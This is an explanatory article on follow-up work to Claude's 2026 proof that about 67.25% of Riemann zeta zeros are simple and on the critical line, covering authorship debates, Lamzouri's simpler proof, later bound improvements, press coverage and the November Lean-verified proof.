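
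The first version of the August paper clearly conflicts with this rule. The arXiv version follows it on responsibility but not on credit, because the note on the first page credits Claude with the discovery. Crediting Alpöge and Furman with the discovery would satisfy the rule, but it would be false by their own account. The declaration also suggests that AI can obscure the collective human work behind a result but does not replace it. On that view, much of the credit belongs to Montgomery, Aryan and the others in the table. It is reasonable to credit them for the parts they supplied, but none of them found the rank–trace inequality.

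David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally "bundled together a lot of things". An author has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and can answer questions about the work, and other people judge the author's ability by the work. He argues that a language model cannot fill all these roles. In August, Claude had the idea and wrote the first text, while Alpöge and Furman took responsibility and became the people to contact with questions. Sumner started the search but filled none of these roles.

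*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, mentions several mathematicians who did not sign the declaration because they would sometimes name an AI system as the author of a valid proof. The blogger defends the declaration's rule as a political position and says that it does not follow from the concept of an author. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers takes an intermediate view of an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry. He notes that the model used substantial mathematics by people, but thinks that no person should get credit for the solution itself.

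AI companies have no common practice either. Since that disproof in May, OpenAI has put only the company's name on its mathematical results, while Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. Quanta Magazine says Anthropic names Claude, which is true of the first version of the August paper but not the arXiv version.

Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, has rules that would suit the August proof better than an ordinary byline. A person must take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and must disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. The note on the first page of the arXiv version gives some of this information, but an ordinary citation leaves it out and credits, by surname, two people who say they did not find the argument.

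## Which later papers simplified or improved the result?

On 1 October 2026, Live Science reported that Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis had led Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine in France, to a breakthrough. In a paper dated 9 September, he gave a simpler proof of the August bounds of 67.25% and 83.62% and added two new bounds. Others then improved these figures, but apart from one unverified preprint, nobody raised any of them by more than 0.14 of a percentage point. The November proof has since overtaken most of these bounds.

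### Lamzouri's inequality

Lamzouri turns and rescales the complex plane so that the zeros on the critical line become real numbers with an average gap of 1. Each pair of zeros off the line becomes mirror images above and below the real axis, such as 5 + 0.2i and 5 − 0.2i. Counting the simple zeros on the line then means counting the real numbers that occur only once.

For any finite collection of points with this mirror symmetry, he proves that

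number of simple real points ≥ 2 × (number of points) − Σ K(z − s)²

Repeated points count as often as they occur. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of points z and s, including each point paired with itself. K is the Fourier transform of the square of a window, scaled so that K(0) = 1. For the flat window, K(u)² is (sin πu / πu)², the weight Montgomery used in 1973.

If all the points are real, no term is negative, and the inequality follows from Montgomery's argument. The difficulty comes from non-real points, which can make some terms negative. For example, with the flat window and the points 0, 2 + i and 2 − i, the pairs that join 0 to the other two points contribute −6.5 to the sum, while 2 + i and 2 − i paired with each other contribute about 3,632. Lamzouri bounds the whole sum at once, so he doesn't need each term to be non-negative.

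### The proof of the inequality

The proof uses a Hilbert space, where functions have lengths and angles as ordinary vectors do. Lamzouri assigns each point z a function f_z, the window multiplied by a wave of frequency z. If z is real, f_z has length 1. For a mirror pair, the two functions are g + ih and g − ih, where the squared length of g exceeds that of h by 1.

He then combines all the points into one function of two variables:

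F(u, v) = Σ f_z(u) × f_z(v)

A short calculation shows that the squared length of F equals Σ K(z − s)². This explains why the whole sum can't be negative, and it turns the problem into finding a lower bound for the length of F.

To find one, Lamzouri measures F along a set of perpendicular directions, which gives a real number α for each direction. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of the α's add up to no more than the squared length of F. The α's themselves add up to the number of points, N. Let n be the number of simple real points, and let b be the number of multiple real points plus the number of mirror pairs, counting each location once. He chooses the directions in three steps:

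- He starts with b directions that cover the multiple real points and the g's. Their α's add up to at least 2b, because every multiple point or mirror pair accounts for at least two points. Since (α − 2)² ≥ 0, their squares add up to at least 4Σα − 4b, which is at least 2Σα.
- He adds n directions to cover the simple real points. Since (α − 1)² ≥ 0, the squares of these α's add up to at least 2Σα − n.
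- He adds directions to cover the h's. Only the h's have a component along these, and they enter F with a minus sign, so each α is 0 or negative. Hence α² ≥ 2α.

Adding everything up gives Σα² ≥ 2N − n, which is the inequality in another form.

In the earlier example of 12 zeros, with eight simple zeros and two double ones on the line, the α's are eight 1s and two 2s. Their squares add up to 16, and the inequality gives 24 − 16 = 8 simple zeros.

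The squares (x − 1)² and (x − 2)² also appear in the August proof, where Claude applied them to eigenvalues and needed von Neumann's inequality to limit cancellation. Lamzouri's α's are instead the diagonal entries of a matrix in a basis he chooses. In that basis, each h subtracts at most its squared length from the first b directions, and the corresponding g always outweighs this loss.

### Why are the constants the same?

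To apply the inequality to the zeta function, Lamzouri takes all the zeros up to height T and needs the value of Σ K(z − s)². The unconditional version of Montgomery's theorem by Baluyot and colleagues almost supplies it. But their theorem multiplies the term for each pair of zeros ρ and ρ′ by

4 / (4 − (ρ − ρ′)²)

which is close to 1 when the zeros are close together. Lamzouri removes this factor by applying the theorem to two fixed test functions and combining the results. The second test function enters with a coefficient of 1/(4 log² T), so its contribution disappears as T grows.

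This leaves R × N, where R is the same as in the August proof (4/3 for the flat window and 1.3275 for the cosine). The inequality therefore gives a proportion of 2 − R for simple zeros on the line, and a variant gives (3 − R)/2 for distinct zeros. Both proofs minimize R over the choice of window, so they must give the same constants.

Lamzouri finds Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism "not immediately transparent". His version is easier to follow, partly because it doesn't use a matrix built from about N test functions. He applies the inequality to exactly the zeros he wants to count, so he doesn't have to estimate the effect of zeros just outside the range. But he takes the pair total from a published theorem, whereas Claude's paper calculates it from the primes. Six number theorists read a draft of Lamzouri's paper, including Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, who had read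 Claude's manuscript in August.

### Two new bounds

Lamzouri's first new result is that the proportion of zeros that are simple and the proportion on the critical line average at least 83.62%. If only 67.25% of the zeros had one of these properties, for example, then 100% would have to have the other.

For the 12 zeros, counted with multiplicity, the flat window guarantees that the number of simple zeros plus the number of zeros on the line is at least 3 × 12 − 16 = 20. If eight zeros are simple and on the line, the other four can be two double zeros on the line, which gives 8 + 12 = 20, or two off-line pairs of simple zeros, which gives 12 + 8 = 20. These four can't all be both multiple and off the line, because the sum would then be 8 + 8 = 16.

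The other new result is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both, so at most 11.24% are both multiple and off the line. This share is limited because such zeros add a lot to the sum of squares, which is bounded. A pair of double zeros off the line but very near it acts like a single zero of multiplicity 4, so its four zeros contribute 16 to the sum, while four well-separated simple zeros contribute only 4.

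If contributions never overlapped, the same reasoning would give 89.08%. Baluyot and colleagues had obtained that figure by assuming that all the zeros lie extremely close to the line. Lamzouri gets slightly less without the assumption, because he controls only the total of the α's for multiple zeros and off-line pairs. He has to allow for overlaps making the α's more equal, which would reduce the sum of their squares. The November proof that every zero is on the line has since raised the 88.76% to 100%.

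After Lamzouri had finished the paper, AxiomProver, an AI system made by the company Axiom Math, used its text to write Lean certificates without human help. Lean has fully checked the Hilbert space inequality, but the certificate for the main theorem assumes the theorem of Baluyot and colleagues and the formula for the number of zeros. It therefore guarantees less than Claude's Lean proof, which assumes neither.

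### Gains from overlapping zeros

Lamzouri's inequality is exact only if the simple zeros on the line don't overlap, meaning that K is 0 for every pair of them. The flat window allows this, because its K is 0 at every whole number of average gaps. For the cosine window, K is first 0 at about 1.057 gaps and next at about 2.030. If three consecutive zeros are spaced 1.057 gaps apart, the outer two are 2.115 gaps apart, where K is not 0. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable with this window, and it increases the sum of squares. The primes determine that sum, so double zeros and off-line pairs can contribute less to it.

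*More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Knausgård, 2026) lists preprints and code repositories, posted outside arXiv, that claim improved bounds. A GitHub user called ainta posted a bound of 67.3% for simple zeros on the line on 11 August, one day after Anthropic's announcement. The user tawanerguo-cn reached 67.319% the same day, and trmdy reached 67.331% on 12 August. K. Singh posted the highest of these bounds, 67.345%, on 30 August. None of them had been refereed by late September.

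The best of these methods use seven consecutive zeros instead of three. In Knausgård's version, a weighted sum of the squared overlaps, plus 1/2736 of the distance from the first zero to the seventh, is always at least 0.004455. Zeros would not overlap if they were far apart, but their average spacing is fixed, so they can't all be far apart. A computer proves the inequality by dividing the possible arrangements into boxes and checking each one with interval arithmetic. Knausgård reran the search on other hardware and confirmed all 2,168,370 boxes and sub-boxes, but he did not check the program line by line.

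Wang (2026), in *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, improved on the August result on 22 September without a large computer search. He adds the overlap to Lamzouri's inequality as an extra term and estimates it by hand for groups of three zeros. If three simple zeros on the line lie within 3.72 average gaps, their squared overlaps add up to at least 7.4 × 10⁻⁷. This estimate is very cautious, because the true value for three zeros spaced 1.057 average gaps apart is about 0.0011. His bound for simple zeros on the line is therefore only 0.0000067 of a percentage point above the August bound.

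Four days later, Knausgård improved the bound for distinct zeros to 83.699%. Earlier authors had counted only the overlaps between simple zeros, but he proves a matrix inequality that also keeps the gain when some of the zeros are double. The improvement covers about a sixth of the distance from the August bound to 84.09%, the method's ceiling for distinct zeros. Lean has checked the matrix inequalities and the final arithmetic, but not the pair correlation theorem or the inequality for seven zeros.

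In October 2026, Cobeli and Zaharescu's *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* applied the same idea to zeros that are simple or on the line. It uses a window with three extra cosine terms, which raises R from 1.3275 to 1.3313. The higher R alone would weaken the result, but the window also forces larger overlaps between neighbouring zeros, which more than offset the loss. The proportion rises from 88.762% to 88.893%, just above 8/9.

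| Paper | Simple and on the line | Distinct | Simple or on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| August proof | 67.250070% | 83.625035% | – |
| Lamzouri | 67.250070% | 83.625035% | 88.762% |
| Wang | 67.250077% | 83.625039% | – |
| Knausgård | – | 83.699288% | – |
| Cobeli and Zaharescu | – | – | 88.893% |

AI systems did much of this work too. Knausgård calls his paper "primarily an experiment in AI-assisted mathematical research". He says that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, under his direction, helped substantially with the arguments, the Lean code and much of the text, and he takes full responsibility for the content. The window he uses came from a session that another person ran with several AI models, and a third person worked with Codex to adjust the inequality for seven zeros.

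### Does the 79.62% preprint break the ceiling?

On 17 August, H. Yang and S. Yang posted a preprint with a bound of 79.62% for simple zeros on the critical line. This bound can exceed the 68.2% ceiling because that ceiling applies only to arguments from pair totals. According to Knausgård, Yang and Yang also use sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues, up to the sixth.

The weakness is in how Yang and Yang calculate those sums. They describe their result as a candidate whose analytic part is not yet verified, so 79.62% is not yet a theorem. Knausgård leaves it out of his list of known bounds, but he mentions neither a specific error nor a withdrawal. The unverified part is probably the hard part, because with a full-length window even the fourth powers require facts about primes that nobody had proved by August. The result would still be useful if correct, because the best proved bound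 for simple zeros is now 70.4%.

### Short ranges of heights

The August theorem covers the zeros between T and 2T. Wang (2026), in *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, dated 8 October, proves that in the much shorter range from T to T + T^(3/4), more than 41.9% of the zeros are simple and on the critical line once T is large enough. When T is 10¹², that range is a thousandth as long as the one from T to 2T.

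Lamzouri's inequality applies without any change, since it holds for every finite collection of points with the mirror symmetry. The loss occurs on the side of the primes. A wave has less room to cancel in a short range, so for a range of length T^θ, Wang can use only prime powers up to about T^θ. This requires a narrower window, and R becomes

θ/2 + (1/√2) × cot(θ/√2)

At θ = 1 this is the familiar 1.3275, and at θ = 3/4 it is 1.581. It reaches 2 at θ = 0.5501, where the bound for simple zeros on the line falls to 0. Steuding's 2002 result, the previous one of this kind, needed θ of at least 0.552. A modified inequality gives a positive proportion of distinct zeros however small θ is, for example at least 24.58% at θ = 1/4.

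### Selberg's method again

In September, Pearce-Crump obtained a bound of 6.78% from Selberg's method. He wants a method that could also work for L-functions where the stronger methods may not be available, and he doesn't present this figure as competing with the two-thirds bound.

His paper also corrects a 1974 result by Zhuravlev, who used Selberg's method to get a proportion of 2/21, or 9.5%, in a Russian paper that few Western mathematicians knew. Pearce-Crump found that Zhuravlev had lost a factor of 2 in one inequality, which made the result four times too large. The corrected proportion is 2.48%. Most of the increase from 2.48% to 6.78% comes from exactly calculating a sum that Zhuravlev had only estimated.

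### Could someone have proved it in 2000?

*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 16 November 2026) gives another proof of the 67.25% bound, for ζ and for any fixed Dirichlet L-function. The proof is based on two papers from around 2000. In one, Bombieri counts positive and negative directions. In the other, M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu study pair correlation for a wide class of L-functions without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. All three were at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in spring 2000, where Bombieri was lecturing on his work and Murty and Zaharescu were finishing theirs.

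To join the two, Ye still needs a form of the rank–trace inequality. The proof of it is short. Take P, Q and Q₋ from the August proof, where P contains the simple zeros on the line. Let E be the matrix that leaves the directions of P unchanged and sends every perpendicular direction to 0. The sum of the squared entries of P − Q₋ − E can't be negative, and expanding it gives

‖P − Q₋‖² ≥ n − 2 tr Q₋

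where n is the number of simple zeros on the line. This single step replaces von Neumann's inequality. The rest of the argument, with (x − 2)² ≥ 0 for the positive part of Q, is the same as before.

Ye's proof shows that the tools were available 26 years earlier. But Ye already knew the answer and which two ingredients to combine, so the proof doesn't show that anyone was close to using the tools in this way. If Ye is right about what Murty and Zaharescu had done, they deserve part of the credit Aryan now has for the unconditional pair total.

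### A mistaken proof of the whole hypothesis

*Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents an elementary proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof is wrong, and the paper doesn't improve any of these proportions.

It starts from the functional equation in the form

ζ(s) = E(s) × ζ(1 − s)

where E(s) is here an explicit function. Yin and colleagues show that, above a height of about 6.3, the absolute value of E(s) is different from 1 everywhere off the critical line. They conclude that ζ(s) and ζ(1 − s) can't be equal there, so they can't both be 0. But if both are 0, the equation reads 0 = E(s) × 0, which is true whatever the value of E(s). The argument fails at exactly the points it is about.

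The same mistaken argument would imply that all zeros of the Davenport–Heilbronn function above some height lie on the critical line, which is false. Yin and colleagues also deduce that the derivative of ζ has no zeros with real part between 0 and 1/2. Speiser proved in 1934 that this statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so it is true because of Alpöge and Claude's November proof, not because of the argument by Yin and colleagues.

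### From proportions to gaps

In November, Lamzouri (2026), in *The distribution of small gaps between zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, returned to pair correlation to study a different question, how small the gaps between neighbouring zeros are for a positive proportion of the zeros. The best upper bound known without the Riemann hypothesis was 0.99999764 of the average gap, and he lowered it to 0.7892.

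The proof has two cases. If a positive proportion of the zeros are multiple or off the line, they have neighbours at the same height, so those gaps are 0 and the result follows. Otherwise almost all the zeros are simple and on the line, as they would be under the Riemann hypothesis. Lamzouri then uses a theorem of Conrey's, which limits how many zeros lie far from the line, to show that the few exceptions hardly change the pair totals. The rest of the argument resembles earlier proofs that assumed the hypothesis. Those proofs had already reached every value above 0.5, and the November proof does so without that assumption.

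In his September paper, Lamzouri discussed Claude's proof at length and thanked Axiom Math for the Lean certificates. In the acknowledgments of the November paper, he stated that it "contains no AI generated text or ideas".

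## How did Scientific American and other outlets report it?

Reporters were mostly right on the main point, that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. They were less accurate about how Claude had worked and in their headlines, several of which announced progress or a breakthrough on the hypothesis. Most of the coverage drew on Anthropic's announcement or Joseph Howlett's article in Scientific American, so errors and omissions in either tended to reappear elsewhere.

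### "No closer to being solved"

Howlett's article appeared on 12 August, two days after the announcement. The headline on the page is "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem", and the one in the browser tab is "No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math".

Anthropic had never claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, and said in the second paragraph of its announcement that it had failed to. Still, by 12 August some news sites were advertising a breakthrough on the hypothesis, so the headline's blunt "no" was a useful reply to them. But someone who reads only the headline doesn't learn that Claude proved anything, though the line below it mentions "significant progress on a related problem".

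Howlett opens by calling the Riemann hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". He had good evidence, since James Maynard told him there was "no pathway" from approaches of this kind to the hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect one either. His judgment has held up, because the November proof uses other methods.

Howlett also writes that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis, a claim too broad for any reporter to check. A reader who concluded that a proof was still far off would have been wrong by 20 November, when Alpöge announced one, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

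The magazine's coverage had been more generous in 2024, when Maynard and Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved a new limit on the number of possible exceptions to the hypothesis. Its headline was *The Biggest Problem in Mathematics Is Finally a Step Closer to Being Solved*. The article quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who called the result a remarkable breakthrough but "still very far from fully resolving this conjecture".

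The stricter wording of 2026 would also have suited the 2024 result, which was more useful than the August theorem but didn't bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nearer. Maynard told Quanta Magazine that limiting the exceptions can often be as good as having the hypothesis itself, because similar results about primes follow. The August theorem was less useful in this way because it put no limit on how far from the line the remaining zeros could be.

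Howlett overstates the August theorem by calling it AI's first major advance toward understanding "the distribution of prime numbers." Both main theorems in the paper are about zeros, and neither gives a new fact about primes.

### Why 100% would not have won the prize

Howlett correctly explains that even a bound of 100% would not have earned the million dollars, because it would still have allowed a "minuscule subset" of zeros off the line. He does not make clear that this subset, though minuscule as a proportion of all the zeros, could be infinite.

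He describes the function more loosely. He calls Riemann its creator, though Euler had studied the sum more than a century earlier. He writes that any input gives an infinite sum that adds up to the output, but the original sum doesn't converge at the nontrivial zeros. His statement of the hypothesis is false because it leaves out the trivial zeros. None of this affects his account of what Claude proved.

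The technology site TechSpot retold the story a day later in *Anthropic's Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which links to Howlett's article. The full headline accurately adds that Claude "found something new instead". TechSpot also says correctly that a higher percentage would not prove the hypothesis, but the reason it gives is that no finite calculation can rule out exceptions farther along. That reason applies to checking zeros one by one, not to proving what percentage of them lie on the line.

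That is true of computer searches, but the August theorem was not proved by checking zeros one at a time. It allows exceptions for the reason Howlett gives.

### Two sessions become one

Howlett writes that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated "the vetting work" to 60 copies of itself. According to Anthropic's announcement, the 650 ideas came from the earlier session, and only 13 of the 60 subagents were assigned to check arguments.

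The mistake misleads readers about how Claude found the theorem. The subagents did nearly all the mathematics, but Howlett describes one Claude having the ideas and its assistants filtering them. His version also obscures an instructive comparison between the session with 650 ideas, which produced nothing, and a differently organised one that succeeded.

Howlett writes that Claude "quickly gave up" on the Riemann hypothesis and turned to a similar-sounding question. But Claude spent the whole July session on the hypothesis, and the coordinator was still assigning new approaches to it about 21 hours into the August session. Alpöge and Furman write in Appendix B that the work behind the theorem "was not aimed at proportions of zeros".

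That overstates how accidental the result was, but Howlett's description fits only the later step from one half to two thirds, which was deliberate. He could not have read Appendix B, which dates from 21 August, but Anthropic's announcement had already called the result an "unintended byproduct".

He also attributes the attempt to a team at Anthropic that thought Claude "should have a go". The announcement mentions only one employee, Sumner.

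The Spanish news agency Europa Press compressed the story even more in *Un modelo inédito de Anthropic logra un avance significativo* (2026). It attributed the 650 ideas, the 60 subagents and the 31 million tokens to 36 hours of continuous autonomous work, but the ideas came from July and the token count covers both sessions. Europa Press used the footnote on the subagents' roles but left out the two that helped write the paper, so its figures add up to 58. It also dated the announcement to Sunday, although 10 August was a Monday.

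吕 (2026) left out the July session in an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, *Anthropic没能证明黎曼猜想，但60个子智能体破了科研纪录* ("Anthropic couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, but 60 subagents broke a research record"). The headline credits all 60 subagents, but 吕 writes that only two of them found the key ideas.

Yicai also reports, citing only unspecified disclosures, that Sumner thought of the task during a morning run. The story may be true, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Alpöge and Furman's account mentions it.

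### A breakthrough on which problem?

The most common fault in the headlines was to tie the result to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Early on 11 August, Chinese time, the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* (2026) ("Anthropic's mysterious internal model achieves a breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis"). The financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried the same text under the same headline about an hour later.

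Both copies came from an account called AI寒武纪, so they count as one report. The report opens with the claim that Anthropic has just announced a mathematical breakthrough on the hypothesis, though Anthropic did not use the word "breakthrough" in its announcement. The rest is close to a translation of that announcement, and readers learn within a few lines that Claude did not prove the hypothesis. The account usefully adds that mathematicians had raised the proportion by only 0.8 percentage points in the previous 37 years, which is correct if one counts from Conrey's 1989 result.

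Europa Press likewise began with "significant progress" on the hypothesis and explained further down that the progress was on a lower bound. It called the 25.6-point increase unprecedented, but Levinson's 1974 proof raised the proportion by more than 30 points, from a few per cent at most to over a third.

The gap between headline and text is widest in Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), which first appeared on its sister site eWeek. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, but Claude made progress on a much younger problem, since Selberg first proved that a positive proportion of the zeros lie on the critical line in 1942. The text, however, says that Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, quotes Anthropic's statement that the techniques were unlikely to lead to a proof, and describes the achievement as narrower than a solution.

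TechCrunch probably made a similar claim. The newsletter AInauten used the headline *An unreleased Anthropic model made progress* on one of math's biggest unsolved problems. A news digest from KIT (2026), a German university, links to a TechCrunch article of 11 August whose address begins with the same words. AInauten also calls the result a "partial step" and "genuine headway" on a 150-year-old problem, and it comes closest of all these reports to treating the new bound as part of an unfinished proof.

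In September the news site Axios mentioned the result in *AI is changing math*, an article prompted by the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It described Claude's work as a major improvement on "decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis". This wording is defensible, because the earlier bounds are decades-old work related to the hypothesis. But Axios doesn't mention zeros or say that the proportion proven to lie on the line rose from 41.6% to 67.2%, so a reader can't tell what improved.

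Outlets probably chose these headlines partly because the Riemann hypothesis is famous, while the problem of what proportion of the zeros lie on the critical line has no common name. Readers who don't know what the zeros are wouldn't understand "two thirds of the zeros." TechSpot's headline was still both short and accurate.

### Is 67.2% a progress bar?

In a subheading of *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，数学家却看懵了* (2026), published on Phoenix (凤凰网), the technology outlet APPSO asked whether Claude had really knocked a large chunk off the Riemann hypothesis's "health bar", as if the hypothesis were the final opponent in a video game. The headline means "Claude fails in its attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians are baffled".

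APPSO answers no in the text and warns readers not to think that the hypothesis is 67.2% finished. The image in the subheading is misleading, but the explanation below it is better than those in several more sober reports. The article does not support the headline's claim that mathematicians were baffled, since it quotes no mathematician's reaction to the result.

The Chinese business site Huxiu published the most accurate report of the first two days, *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界* (冷眸, 2026), which used Claude's paper as well as Anthropic's announcement. The headline means "Claude fails in its attempt at the Riemann hypothesis but improves a mathematical lower bound that had lain dormant for decades". "Dormant for decades" is a little strong, because the article itself dates the previous record to 2020.

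Huxiu gives the more exact constant, 0.6725, and quotes the paper's statement that the results have "no bearing" on the Riemann hypothesis in either direction. It explains that the paper does not show that the remaining third of the zeros are off the line. It also reports the method's ceiling of about 0.68185 for simple zeros, along with Claude's estimates of how much more information about pairs of zeros it would take to reach a bound of 70%, 80% or 90%.

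The method must stop near 68%, which is the best evidence that the percentage doesn't measure progress toward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who knows this won't expect the figure to reach 75% next month. None of the other reports from August mentions the limit, though it was in the paper Anthropic released with the announcement.

### Who gets a mention?

Howlett quotes Maynard's praise for the credit Anthropic gave to earlier work, but doesn't name any of the mathematicians who did that work. The table shows what each report included about the people behind the result and the checks on it. It leaves out Riemann and counts outside opinions only if they are about Claude's theorem.

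| Report | Earlier mathematicians named | Checks mentioned | Outside opinions quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howlett | none | none | Maynard, Sutherland |
| Europa Press | none | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean | none |
| Yicai | none | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean | none |
| Wallstreetcn | Montgomery, Baluyot and colleagues, Bombieri | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean, Conrey and Goldston | none |
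| APPSO | Montgomery, Baluyot and colleagues, Bombieri | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean, Conrey and Goldston | none |
| Huxiu | the same, plus Hardy, Selberg, Levinson and Conrey | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean, Conrey and Goldston | none |
| Channel Insider | Baluyot and colleagues, Bombieri | Anthropic's mathematicians, Lean, Conrey and Goldston | none |
| Axios | none | none | Sutherland |

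Howlett doesn't mention that a computer had verified the proof or that two specialists had read the paper, which is the most serious gap in his article. He reports that mathematicians are impressed, but that alone gives readers little reason to believe a proof that a language model had written at most two weeks earlier.

Some writers who mentioned the checks undervalued them. Channel Insider wrote on 17 August that the result could become important "if the proof holds up" under wider scrutiny, a week after Anthropic published the Lean version. AInauten considered a result like this worthless without review by human mathematicians, although Lean had already checked the proof. APPSO was more exact, explaining that Lean confirms the logic of whatever someone has formalised, and that a quick reading by experts is not the same as long scrutiny by the whole field.

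None of these reports names Aryan. The Chinese articles appeared before Anthropic added him to its announcement. Channel Insider still used the list without him on 17 August, although eWeek may have published the text earlier.

The last column shows how few independent opinions there were. Only Howlett had interviewed anyone outside Anthropic about the theorem. TechSpot reused his quotations from Maynard and Sutherland, and credited Scientific American for the first. Axios reused Sutherland's without saying where it came from. The outside opinions in all three articles therefore came from one reporter's interviews with two experts, though someone who read all three might think several reporters had consulted experts and heard the same thing.

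### "Believe in yourself"

Almost every report that describes the run at any length includes Sumner's encouragement. Howlett gives it one sentence, in which Anthropic's staff tell Claude to "believe in itself". Anthropic's wording was "believe in yourself", and Howlett changed the pronoun inside the quotation marks. The error is minor, but it shows where other writers got their information, since TechSpot has the same altered words and attributes them to Anthropic.

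APPSO repeatedly joked that Sumner's main job was to give Claude emotional support. It called this "cyber-mysticism", but then seriously credited his encouraging messages with keeping Claude going to the end. Anthropic had made a more tentative claim about the encouragement. Axios used the same messages to argue that researchers prompt these models in a surprisingly informal way. Sumner's messages were informal, but the coordinator's briefs to its subagents were long and technical.

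Anthropic had published E2's transcript, including its brief, but none of the reports in the table explains that E2 was looking for something else, or that the coordinator expected E2's claim to be wrong and sent it to hostile reviewers. Those facts explain more about how Claude reached a correct theorem than a non-mathematician's encouragement does, but the story of the encouragement is easier to tell and takes their place.

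### How much of the coverage came from Anthropic?

Anthropic supplied most of the coverage's content and much of its emphasis. Its announcement opened with the hypothesis and the million-dollar prize before turning to the lower bound, and most reporters kept that order. Anthropic also described the bound as the fraction of zeros that "satisfy the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the hypothesis sound like a test that each zero passes or fails, with 67.2% as the score. "Lie on the critical line" would have been harder to misread. Europa Press, Yicai and AI寒武纪 used versions of Anthropic's phrase.

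The press took its figure for the previous record from Anthropic's announcement. Every report that includes the figure gives it as 41.6%, and Huxiu also gives 41.66%, but Pratt and colleagues had proved 41.7%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that nobody compared the announcement with the earlier paper.

Yicai, APPSO, AI寒武纪 and Channel Insider also repeat Anthropic's caution that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the careful sentences in these reports come from Anthropic. The outlets themselves added the word "breakthrough" and the descriptions of mathematicians as baffled.

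The company had less success in drawing attention to the mathematics. It ended the announcement by suggesting that Claude, "like many of us", underestimates the rate of AI progress, and the Chinese articles by Yicai, APPSO and AI寒武纪 all repeat the remark. Yicai concludes that the process matters more than the number, because leading models can now do independently what people had failed to do for decades. But the proof depends on earlier work, none of which the article mentions. Huxiu concludes that a company able to sell this kind of research would compete for research and development budgets, not just for the office software market.

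Live Science reversed this emphasis when it covered Lamzouri's new proof on 1 October. In the headline, it called Claude's run a "failed attempt" that led a mathematician to a breakthrough, and in the line below, it named inspiration as the useful thing Claude produced. But in the article, it acknowledged that Claude had made a huge leap on a related problem.

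## What did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 change?

On 20 November 2026, 102 days after the August announcement, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The August proof had placed at least 67.25% of the zeros on the critical line, and the November proof placed every nontrivial zero there. The November proof does not show that the zeros are all simple. But older theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally, and some of them give higher figures for simple and distinct zeros than the August proof does.

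Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). He admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof, and promised to write it up properly.

The Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. The formal statement was also easier to trust than in August, when Anthropic supplied the file stating the theorem. This time Mathlib already contained the definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the community wrote its own file to isolate it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem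 matched it.

That endorsement covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but the archive contains four more theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to all Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland (2026) confirmed all five in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and so did Rubinstein. Both call the result for Dirichlet L-functions the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name other mathematicians sometimes use for the same statement about a much wider class of functions. Alpöge expects to extend the proof further but has not yet done so.

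### Did the November proof use anything from August?

Alpöge traces his argument back to Sergei Stepanov's work on curves over finite fields, in passages of the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. To find an upper limit on the number of points on such a curve, Stepanov constructed a function with a zero of high multiplicity at each point. The function's degree limits its total number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, so dividing that limit by the multiplicity at each point gives an upper limit on the number of points.

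Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a function vanishing many times at a point. Alpöge and Claude imitated this vanishing with theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts.

An online atlas of the Lean code, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), shows what this achieves. The proof is about sums like

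G(y) = Σ Λ(n) × (y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

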